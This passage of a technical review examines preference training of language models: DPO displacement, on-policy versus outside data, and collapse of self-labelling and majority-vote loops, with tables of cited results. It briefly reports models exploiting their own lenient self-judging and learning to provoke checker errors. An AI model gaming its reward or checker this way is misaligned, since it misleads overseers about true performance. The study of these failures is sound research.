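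Mouiche and Bahi also partly corrected Ren and Sutherland, who had proposed supervised training on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected one would no longer be so unlikely. In Ren and Sutherland's test, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time after four passes of DPO. Mouiche and Bahi found that the chosen answers still lost 12.2 with this extra training, although unrelated answers lost less than they had without it.

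*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same. They often occur together, but the one-token experiment with "No" and "Never" suggests that they are distinct. Both tokens have the same context in that experiment, so the softmax squeezing cancels, and the loss of probability must come from the shared representation. A developer can reduce squeezing by avoiding rejected answers to which the model assigns low probability, but reducing displacement may also require pairs whose answers differ more.

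### Why push answers down at all?

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* against training only on good answers to avoid both problems, particularly when the starting model is unlikely to produce the best ones.

In one test, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote. DPO shortened the model's answers much more than supervised training on the preferred answers did. The two methods did about equally well when the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model already wrote. Using fresh samples from the current model helped a lot with the first reward and little with the second. Combining fresh samples with DPO worked best when the target length was far from what the starting model usually wrote.

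Tajwar and colleagues also found that the chosen answers became less likely when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on the AlpacaFarm dataset. DPO still achieved higher reward than supervised training on the chosen answers. The chosen answers became more likely when they used a larger Mistral model and pairs whose answers came from models of different ability. They attribute the difference to the greater contrast within the pairs and the model's capacity.

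Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest newer evidence in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, only by lowering the probability of the models' own wrong answers. The share of problems solved within k attempts rose for nearly every k. Qwen3-4B solved 94.0% on the first attempt, about the same as with GRPO, which uses both right and wrong answers. This matches the last column of the table above, since lowering the probability of a frequent mistake frees a lot of probability for the alternatives.

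Qwen3-4B had good alternatives available, since it already solved 94.5% of the same test problems in its separate "thinking" mode. But if a poorly aligned model learns to avoid one list of laundry questions, most of the freed probability will go to other lists. *ANCORA* (2026) makes this argument about reinforcement learning when valid answers are rare. A small sample contains only a few of the many possible errors, so the model learns to avoid those few instead of bad answers in general, and correct answers can become less likely too. *SPS* (2026) also describes squeezing in reinforcement learning, so fresh samples reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the model still occasionally draws unlikely tokens.

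Researchers also disagree about what makes a negative example useful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write plausible wrong solutions, citing evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. But a near miss resembles the right answer, and displacement occurs when the two are similar. Near misses probably help most when the model has enough capacity to represent the difference, which a weak model may lack.

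Some developers already filter negative examples, the answers they train a model to give less often. DeepSeek-V3.2's training skips a below-average answer if the current model's probabilities have moved too far from those of the model that wrote it. *CARM* (2026) tested whether such a filter should cover only negative examples. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 75.6% on three years of a school mathematics competition when the filter covered all answers, but 60.3% when it covered only the negative ones. Answers that the model's probabilities have moved too far from can therefore also do harm as positive examples.

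### Which half of the pair matters more

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the two answers separately. They started with a supervised eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For each prompt, they took five answers from existing datasets and other models and ranked them with a reward model. Before DPO, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, was 12.7%. The table shows the results for about 42,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset.

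| Quality of the answer that varies | Best answer chosen, rejected answer varies | Worst answer rejected, chosen answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the result by eleven points, compared with three for the rejected answer. Pan and colleagues also separated quality from contrast by keeping the chosen answers fixed and varying only the reward gap. A larger gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

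Even training on pairs of a low-ranked and a bottom-ranked answer doubled the win rate, so a model can still learn something from two poor answers. However, "low" here is relative to answers from other capable models. With the same kind of pair from a smaller dataset, the win rate rose only to 15.2%, and the score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.3% to 66.5%.

Their theory also favours the chosen answer, though less clearly. If chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

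π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [ π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ]^(1/β)

When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_w. The weak model, trained on its best-of-eight answers, would then give a good answer 8% of the time. At the more common setting of β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the same data would in theory produce good answers 98% of the time. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve, but the formula alone does not imply such a limit. However, the formula assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution, and neither assumption holds when a weak model trains on its own samples.

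Another of their experiments kept the best answers as the chosen ones but sampled the rejected ones from the model during training. It scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised training on the chosen answers alone. The small difference makes sense because the gradients from a model's unselected samples average to zero, so the part of the update that lowers the probability of rejected answers nearly cancels at first. Zhu, Xia and colleagues instead lowered the probability of only those answers that a checker had found to be wrong, which gives the update a direction.

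Pan and colleagues also mixed on-policy data into the fixed dataset. With good chosen answers, a 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor chosen answers, the same share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. A 20% share did no better in either case. So the model's own samples usefully supplemented good answers from elsewhere, but did not make up for a lack of them. In a self-labelling loop, the chosen answers usually have to come from the model's own samples.

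### Losing variety

Repeated training on a few similar answers also narrows the range of answers the model produces. Suppose a model gives one useful reply 6% of the time and a different, equally useful one 2% of the time. Eight samples will include the first reply 39% of the time and the second 15% of the time. Supervised training then raises the probability of the sampled replies and lowers the probability of all others, including any useful reply that wasn't sampled. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies a further bias in reinforcement learning, which gives larger updates to correct answers that are already likely.

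Zhu, Xia and colleagues saw this narrowing when they trained only on correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems on the first attempt than it had before this training, but fewer when allowed more than eight attempts per problem. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, dropped quickly. Training only on wrong answers kept entropy close to its original level.

A small vision-language model, which processes both images and text, lost accuracy in a similar setting. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (Kulkarni, 2025) trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to identify features such as the pattern on a suitcase from product photos. After supervised training on 627 labelled examples, the model's accuracy was 75.1%. It then generated seven chains of reasoning for each question about 5,000 unlabelled products, and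 an answer became the label if more than half the chains agreed on it.

Supervised training on the agreeing chains, repeated with fresh labels, lowered accuracy to 66.5%. DPO, with the disagreeing chains as rejected answers, raised it to 85.7%. The amount of data also mattered:

| Unlabelled products | Supervised training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| 2,000 | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| 3,000 | 73.0% | 84.0% |
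| 4,000 | 73.1% | 85.2% |
| 5,000 | 66%–66.5% | 85.7% |

Supervised training therefore helped at first and did harm only as the data grew. Kulkarni suggests that a small model generates very similar chains, so training on them concentrates its probability on the same few tokens and reinforces early mistakes.

This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures can't confirm it, because the two methods also differ in other ways. DPO compares the model with a fixed reference, which limits how strongly training reinforces a pair that the model already separates. DPO also skips every question on which all seven chains agree, because there is no rejected answer to form a pair. Supervised training uses all seven of those chains, although they vary the least, and if they share a mistake, it trains the model on that mistake seven times.

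## Whether repeated rounds correct or amplify the first errors

After one round, the updated model generates the next batch of answers and, in many loops, labels them too. That batch will be better if the model learned something useful, but it will contain more examples of any mistake the model learned.

Take the weak model whose answers are good 1% of the time. Suppose that the labels are perfect and that training makes the model reproduce the selected answers exactly. Best-of-eight then fails only when none of the eight answers is good, so one round changes the share of good answers from p to

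1 − (1 − p)⁸

The share of good answers rises from 1% to 7.7%, then 47%, then 99%. Three rounds of 8 draws per prompt, 24 in total, have the same effect as picking the best of 8³ = 512 answers from the starting model, because each round samples from a model that has already improved. A model that starts with 0.1% good answers needs only about one more round, reaching 98% in the fourth.

This calculation treats all prompts alike and assumes that success on one prompt carries over to the others. In the first round, 92% of prompts have no good answer among their eight, so a model that learned each prompt separately would mostly learn to repeat its middling answers. The batch also has to contain at least one good answer. If 0.01% of the model's answers are good, the 8,000 answers sampled for 1,000 prompts in the first round include no good ones 45% of the time.

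For the second calculation, let the model vote on its own answers. A question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability p, and the majority among three samples becomes the label. The majority is right if all three samples are right or exactly two are, so if training reproduces the labels, one round changes p to

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

| Round | Perfect labels, best of eight | Majority of three, start at 60% | Majority of three, start at 40% |
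|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 47% | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 99% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 3% |

Perfect labels improve any model that is sometimes right, but majority votes improve a model only if its accuracy starts above 50%. With majority votes, a model that starts at 1% accuracy drops to 0.03% after one round.

With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that if the right answer leads the next most common one by a margin Δ, a vote among G samples fails with probability at most (K − 1)·exp(−G·Δ²/2), where K is the number of possible answers. With four answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, about 205 samples are enough to guarantee a label that is at least 95% reliable. A lead of 10 points requires about 819. The bound is cautious,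 so fewer samples may be enough, but it doesn't apply when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which training amplified the first errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on its own majority answers to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. The share of samples that agreed with the majority still rose to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

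### When outside labels are correct

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a more realistic version of the first calculation for DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current model generates two answers to each of n prompts, an outside labeller marks the preferred one, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The starting model remains the reference, so the target distribution does not change.

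The proof covers linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( θ·φ(x,y) )

Here φ(x,y) is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describes an answer. Training changes only the weights θ, which are 0 in the starting model. The target weights θ* are at most a distance R from 0.

Coverage in this setting depends on how much the features vary. If one feature is usefulness and nearly all the sampled answers are equally useless, comparing them reveals little about how much weight usefulness should get. Kim and colleagues find the feature, or combination of features, that varies least in the samples compared with the target, and take the ratio of the two variances. C is the largest value of this ratio for any model within distance R of the target. A model that has reached the target has a ratio of 1.

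If a model is at distance r from the target, one round of training on n pairs brings it to a distance whose square is proportional to C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage within distance r. If n is above a threshold of order C, the first round moves the model closer to the target. Coverage is better there, so the next n pairs are more informative and bring the model closer still. The distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by n. If n is below the threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee.

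To bring the weights within ε of θ*, the total number of labelled pairs is of the order

- C·ln(R/ε) + R²/ε² with fresh pairs in every round
- C/ε² with pairs from the starting model only

up to constants and further logarithms. The second figure is a lower bound for the worst case, and it applies to every learning method, not just DPO. Suppose that C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1. Fresh pairs then cost about 42,000 labels, and pairs from the starting model cost a million. The saving comes from the part of the cost that depends on coverage, which grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The remaining R²/ε² is the ordinary price of precision, and no amount of coverage removes it.

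Repeated rounds do not reduce the size of the first batch, because both approaches need about C pairs before they learn anything reliable, and C is large for a weak starting model. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how coverage improves, Kim and colleagues show that the batches can shrink after the first round, except for one large final batch for precision. They also describe a sampler that does not depend on C and converges in two rounds. It draws half of its data from the current model and half from a distribution computed in advance to make the features vary as informatively as possible. Computing that distribution requires knowing the features of the possible answers to every prompt, which is hardly feasible for free text.

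The experiments used reward models as labellers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Three passes over fixed data gave 41.3%. On Reddit summaries, a smaller model improved steadily over five rounds, while a model trained only on the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then got worse. But the model trained in rounds saw five times as many different pairs, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. Both models were reasonably capable at the start, so the experiments don't test the first batch from a weak model, which takes a lot of sampling to collect.

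The theorem assumes that labels are drawn at random from people's true preferences, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes. If they aren't, Kim and colleagues note, the loop converges to the labeller's preferences instead. Even with good outside labels, replacing the reference with the latest model in every round can over-optimize the model until it gives only its highest-reward answer. REBEL, which works this way, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, when a version that corrects for the accumulated reward was at 44.1%. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

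### When the model rewards what it already finds likely

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies what the loop converges to without an outside labeller. It considers the simplest form of sharpening, in which the reward is the log-probability of the answer under the starting model. Training should then lead to y*(x), the most likely answer to prompt x under that model.

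A model may need training to give its most likely answer because it writes token by token, and the most likely first token need not begin the most likely answer. Suppose that 60% of answers begin with "Use" and split evenly among three continuations, while 40% begin with "Blot" and all continue the same way. Picking the most likely token at each step produces an answer with a probability of 20%, even though another answer has a probability of 40%. Finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case. But if an answer has a probability above one half, picking the most likely token at each step always finds it, so Huang and colleagues use one half as their standard for success.

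The difficulty of sharpening depends on how likely the favourite answer is at the start. They measure this by

C_cov = E[ 1/π₀(y*(x)|x) ]

with the average over prompts. In the worst case, any method that works by sampling answers from the starting model and reading off their probabilities needs at least about

C_cov · log|Π| / ( ε² · (1 + log(C_cov/ε)) )

samples to succeed on all but a share ε of prompts. Π is the set of models that training can produce, and log|Π| measures how large it is. Supervised training on best-of-N answers comes close to this limit. A method that chooses the number of draws separately for each prompt can beat it, as can one that deliberately explores unusual answers, if the set of models has enough structure.

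A model's most likely answer is not necessarily a good one. Huang and colleagues assume that likelier answers tend to be better, and they offer some evidence for this in capable models. Choosing the likeliest of 50 samples often beat token-by-token selection across seven models and six tasks, and Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct mathematics solutions than to its incorrect ones.

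*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the analysis to repeated rounds. The reward is now the log-probability under the current model, so it changes during training. The paper's condition number κ_t is the same average as C_cov, computed for the model after t rounds, so κ₀ describes the starting model. κ₀ is large when that model spreads its probability over many answers. If the most likely token never has a probability above 0.9, κ₀ is at least 37,000 for a hundred-token answer.

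For a single round with n samples, the paper proves that on some problems the failure rate is at least of the order

√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

whatever the algorithm. Failure means that the trained model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. If κ₀·log|Π| is 1,000, then 1,000 samples leave the failure rate at a constant level, and 100,000 bring the bound down to about 10%.

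For T rounds, the paper gives an upper bound on the share of prompts where the favourite answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ. It is of the order

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

where γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite answer and its nearest rival, and c is the smallest probability of any favourite answer. Both are minimums over all prompts and rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, every additional round divides the term containing κ₀ by about 3.3. The paper concludes that repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

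The definition of c weakens that conclusion. The minimum that defines c includes the starting model, so no favourite answer begins with a probability below c, and κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent term, 1/√c. More rounds can at best halve the bound, and a starting model that is very unsure about a few prompts makes the permanent term large. The starting model's influence may well fade faster in practice, since the bound is only an upper limit, but the theorem does not establish this.

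Even a stronger version of the theorem would guarantee only confidence. The paper itself acknowledges that the early rounds do not fit an outside preference. In the wine example with β = 1 and perfect training, each round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Treating each kind of reply as a single answer, this is what three rounds do to the poorly aligned model and to an invented better one:

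| Answer | Poorly aligned model | After three rounds | Better model | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions | 90% | over 99.99% | 25% | 2% |
| Vague reply | 9% | under 0.01% | 35% | 25% |
| Useful reply | 1% | under 0.01% | 40% | 73% |
| Condition number κ | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The poorly aligned model is the better starting point by the paper's measure because it assigns such high probability to its lists. It converges almost at once and stops producing the useful reply. Results from loops with a prompted judge, such as the rising win rates reported by Yuan and colleagues, are not evidence for this theorem, because their reward was a grade rather than a log-probability.

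### Convergence to the first majority answer

Majority voting has a similar end point. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives it from the target formula in the first section. The reward is 1 for solutions that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others, so an ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a wrong answer starts with 40% of the probability and the right one with 30%. With β = 1, three successive updates raise the wrong answer to 64%, 83% and 93%, and lower the right one to 18%, 8% and 3.5%.

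The paper's theorem is that if the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress, the probability of that answer converges to 1. With ideal updates, the gap between that probability and 1 eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. In the limit, the model produces only solutions that end in the first majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training.

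To check the assumptions, the researchers trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. On every problem the most common answer stayed the same, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. A real loop uses far fewer samples. With eight samples, the answer that started lowest, at 6.6%, would appear only 42% of the time, so another answer must win most of the first votes. On such problems, chance may decide which answer the loop settles on.

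The paper also tested whether training changes the answers to individual problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 epochs each. These runs rewarded solutions by their average log-probability per token instead of by majority vote. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its token-by-token choice but did not change whether that choice was correct. In the other three, one choice went from right to wrong and two went from wrong to right. Those two improved because the solutions with the highest reward were usually correct.

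The results were different when the same model trained with majority votes on about 17,000 problems at once. At first, its scores on three mathematics competitions matched or exceeded those of a copy trained on true answers. Later, the share of its samples that agreed with the majority kept rising, but the majority answers used as labels became less accurate and the test scores fell. Changing the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for diverging from the reference model or the number of samples mostly changed when the decline began. With the most stable settings the researchers found, it began after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The timing depended so much on the starting model that the researchers use it as a measure of that model's quality.

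Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution made solutions very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise and fall with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and votes among 32 samples. On two of three training sets, training on these votes roughly matched the best results of training on true answers. On the third and hardest set, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level eventually reached by training on true answers, then deteriorated. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

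Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every problem is an optimal strategy, because the model then always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward. But the theorem about majority answers predicts that each problem will converge to its own first majority, so something must have led the model to a common answer across problems.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

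Training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, because the same weights produce them all. In the early phase, this can help. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measured the updates from individual answers in five models and found that, at practical batch sizes, a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, with the rest coming from other prompts. A wrong label therefore does lasting harm only if the wrong labels on different prompts push the weights in a common direction. Pushes in unrelated directions largely cancel in a big batch.

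In those five models, the errors of majority votes were as unrelated to one another as errors from random rewards. After correction for noise, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true answers. This would explain why models improve at first despite many wrong votes. However, the finding applies to single updates, and the models trained on true answers still performed better in the end. Over repeated rounds, small deviations from the right direction can add up, and errors that were unrelated at the start can begin to push the model in a common direction.

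*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* shows how this could happen in a simple model. Each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −, and half the problems initially lean each way. A problem's preference depends partly on a parameter of its own and partly on one that all the problems share, such as a general bias towards answering +. The average push on a problem from a majority vote of three is

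F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. This is the same expression as the change in p per round in the second calculation above. It is positive above 50% and negative below.

Suppose the model gives + a probability of 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. The two groups' pushes on the shared parameter cancel. If sampling noise then raises both probabilities by one percentage point, to 61% and 41%, the first group pushes up with a force of 0.052 and the second pushes down with 0.044, so the shared bias grows. If the groups start at 90% and 10% instead, the same disturbance produces 0.067 up and 0.076 down, and the bias shrinks. Problems with probabilities between 21% and 79% amplify a shared bias, and those outside this range, where the model is more confident, dampen it.

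Meanwhile, each problem becomes more confident in its own answer and so moves towards the safe region. The number of problems determines which process wins. A problem's own parameter learns only when that problem comes up, which happens less often in a larger set. The shared parameter learns from every problem. In a large set, the individual problems stay uncertain for longer and the common bias has more time to grow. Collapse sets in above a critical number of problems,

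N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / ( λ² · ln(F*/F₀) )

where δ is the size of the initial disturbance, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence, F₀ is the push at the problems' initial confidence, and F* ≈ 0.096 is its value at the dividing line.

In simulations, increasing the initial probability of the preferred answer from 54% to 75% raised the critical number from 189 problems to 8,740. A loop can collapse even when most of its first labels are right. The first majority was right on 80% of the problems, but in the runs that collapsed, accuracy fell to 50% while the self-assigned reward rose to 99.9%. Larger batches helped only a little. When all the problems started above the dividing line, runs never collapsed in this simple model, but each problem kept its first majority answer, right or wrong.

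The prediction about size fits an otherwise puzzling result for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that majority-vote training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so each problem came up 600 times in the smallest set and about 38 times in the set of 512. Too much practice on each problem therefore can't explain the collapse. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. By the end, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting distribution as the one trained on 32. This explanation is compatible with the idea of a growing common bias.

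The direct test of the mechanism used a small Transformer that compared the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. A version with no parameter that could push all answers the same way never collapsed. Restoring such a parameter made collapse return, and virtually every run collapsed once its influence was strong enough. Less confident starting models also collapsed more often. The theory's forecasts, based on each network before label-free training began, separated collapsing runs from stable ones fairly well. But they underestimated the risk, and they matched the more common outcome no more often than always forecasting collapse would have. One network started with hardly any comparison problems in the unstable region, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

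Rewarding the small Transformer for a balanced mix of answers stopped it from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance, and the answers followed some other pattern unrelated to the task. The theory plausibly explains the collapse onto a single answer, but its support so far is limited to one real dependence on the number of problems and experiments on a toy task. Nobody has tested it on a pretrained language model, where the shared directions are more numerous and change during training.

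If a poorly aligned starting model is confident in bad answers, each round makes it more confident in them. If it is uncertain, the outcome of its early votes depends heavily on chance, and a common bias can come to dominate over the course of a large training set.

### What the hopeful results assume

Repeated rounds can help even when the labels are imperfect. The judge in an earlier example accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of the others. If it stays that accurate, each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by nine, and the weak model goes from 1% good answers to 8%, 45%, 88% and 99% over four rounds. A judge that accepts 50% of good answers and 45% of the others needs 44 rounds to get the model past 50%. If a judge accepts good answers less often than the others, good answers become rarer every round.

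*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for whether reinforcement learning corrects or amplifies errors. The outcome depends on J, the rate at which the labeller accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. When J is positive, training pushes the share of incorrect answers towards zero, and labelling noise mainly affects how long this takes. When J is negative, incorrect answers take over.

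J can change as the model changes, even with an outside labeller. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of checker errors, cites a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems. If the 17% and 49% rates applied to the same problems, the checker would accept 83% of wrong answers and 51% of right ones, and training on its labels would make the model worse. According to the survey, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to provoke lead to plateaus or collapse.

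A model's own labels do not always fail, either. In another experiment from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, two small models learned to combine given numbers into a target value and judged their own solutions. Solutions to this task are hard to find but can be checked with arithmetic alone. The accuracy of the self-assigned rewards dipped after about 200 steps, as the models began to exploit their own lenient judging, then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A reward for confidence did much worse on the same task.

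The hopeful results differ from the pessimistic ones in assuming that the labels will still rank good answers above bad ones as the model changes, including on prompts where the model prefers the bad ones. Kim and colleagues assume this by giving the loop exact feedback. The theorems about sharpening and majority votes don't assume it, and they guarantee only that the model will settle on the answers it already preferred. This is an improvement if those answers were good, which for a poorly aligned model they usually aren't.

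## Experiments with stronger and weaker starting models

The weaker and stronger models in the examples so far are invented. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared real language models by putting several through the same two rounds of preference training.

### Two rounds with three models

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the strongest starting model, because Meta had already trained it on human preferences. Zephyr, with seven billion parameters, had received only supervised training on example conversations. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no such training, so Sun and colleagues first trained it for one pass over the same conversations.

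For each model, the experiments compared two sources of answers to the same 61,000 or so prompts. One was UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several other models answer each prompt. The other was the model being trained, which answered each prompt twice. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, marked the better answer in every pair from both sources, so only the answers differed.

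Each round was one pass of DPO. In the second round, the updated model served as the reference and wrote any new answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside answers | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
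| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from outside ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own answers and hardly changed when trained on outside ones.

Training Zephyr on its own answers after outside answers added 12.5 points, about as much as Llama gained at the same stage. Zephyr reached 33.3% in this order but only 22.2% in the reverse order. Llama also did better when its own answers came last, but by four points rather than eleven. Phi-2 stayed between 4.2% and 6.4% whatever it trained on, so its results mainly show that neither source helped much.

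### The two-stage explanation

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes answers that the labeller would rate highly, and it needs varied data to learn what the labeller likes. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes such answers fairly often, and the quality of the data matters more. On this account, Llama began in the second stage, Zephyr moved into it after a round of training with outside answers, and Phi-2 never reached it.

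A third dataset for Zephyr was built to separate the quality of answers from their origin. Llama answered every prompt twice, and PairRM again marked the better answer. In a length-adjusted comparison on 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's answers to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59% of the time. In the first round of training, Llama's answers brought Zephyr to only 13.5%, about the same as Zephyr's own answers did and far below the 20.8% from UltraFeedback. When the first round used UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama's answers raised Zephyr from 20.8% to 29.3%, while a second round on UltraFeedback raised it to only 23.8%.

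Both datasets were off-policy for Zephyr, so the difference between their results must come from something other than whether the data was on-policy. Sun and colleagues attribute the first-round result to the greater diversity of UltraFeedback. They measure diversity as the average difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the model in training. This difference varied widely during training on UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for the pairs from Llama. The measure compares the two answers within a pair, so it is closer to the contrast discussed in earlier sections than to variety across the dataset. DPO also pushes the two probabilities apart, so the measure partly reflects how much the model has learned.

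Contrast is still a plausible explanation, because two samples from one model often resemble each other, while UltraFeedback's pairs usually come from two different models. The result is harder to reconcile with the experiments of Pan and colleagues, in which improving the chosen answers helped much more than widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers. But their pairs came from several models, so even the low-contrast pairs may have differed more than two answers from Llama do.

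UltraFeedback is a fixed dataset, so Zephyr's second round on it repeated pairs the model had already seen, while the answers from Llama were new. This repetition may explain some of the apparent shift from diversity to quality.

### A test for choosing the source

The two-stage account is useful to a developer only if there is a way to tell which stage a model is in. Sun and colleagues propose this test:

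1. Take about 2,000 held-out prompts, each with two outside answers.
2. Have the current model write two answers to each prompt.
3. Let the preference model compare each of the model's answers with each of the outside ones, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the current model wins more than half of the comparisons, train on its own answers. Otherwise, train on the outside ones.

They estimate the cost at 3.2% of one pass of training. The justification starts from a distribution π_G that reproduces the labeller's preferences:

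P(y₁ preferred) = σ( log π_G(y₁|x) − log π_G(y₂|x) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, π_G gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). Unlike the target distribution π*, it does not depend on the starting model or β. Sun and colleagues want training data from whichever source is closer to π_G. Nobody can compute that distance directly, so they compare how often each source ranks two answers in the same order as the labeller. They assume a source always gives its own answers a higher probability than the other source's answers. The current model's ranking therefore matches the labeller's exactly when the labeller prefers the current model's answer, so the measure of agreement reduces to a win rate.

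A model's stage thus depends on the comparison data and the labeller as well as on the model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same model can be in different stages relative to different datasets.

At the start, Llama won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round with outside answers, Zephyr won 66%. Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and they tested each of the five models before training, after a round with outside answers and after a round with its own. The test was right about which source was better in 14 of these 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round with its own answers. That version won 58% of the comparisons judged by PairRM, but outside answers then helped it more than its own did. It won only 46% in a separate, length-adjusted comparison, so which side of the boundary it fell on depended on the judge.

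The test's 14 correct recommendations out of 15 are weaker evidence than they seem. Nine of the cases come from Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, for which the test always recommended outside answers, and in eight of those nine the two sources ended less than two points apart. With hindsight, a simple threshold on the AlpacaEval score before the round does better, since any value between 13.7% and 20.8% sorts all 15 cases correctly. The results therefore support the idea that the starting model's quality matters, but they don't show that the test measures anything else.

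Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on the first three models with SLiC-HF, another method that trains on preference pairs. The test was right in eight of nine cases, though in one the margin was only 0.1 points. In the ninth, training Llama on outside answers and then on its own, as the test recommended, cut its score to 12.7%, about half the original, despite its strong start.

### What else differed between the models

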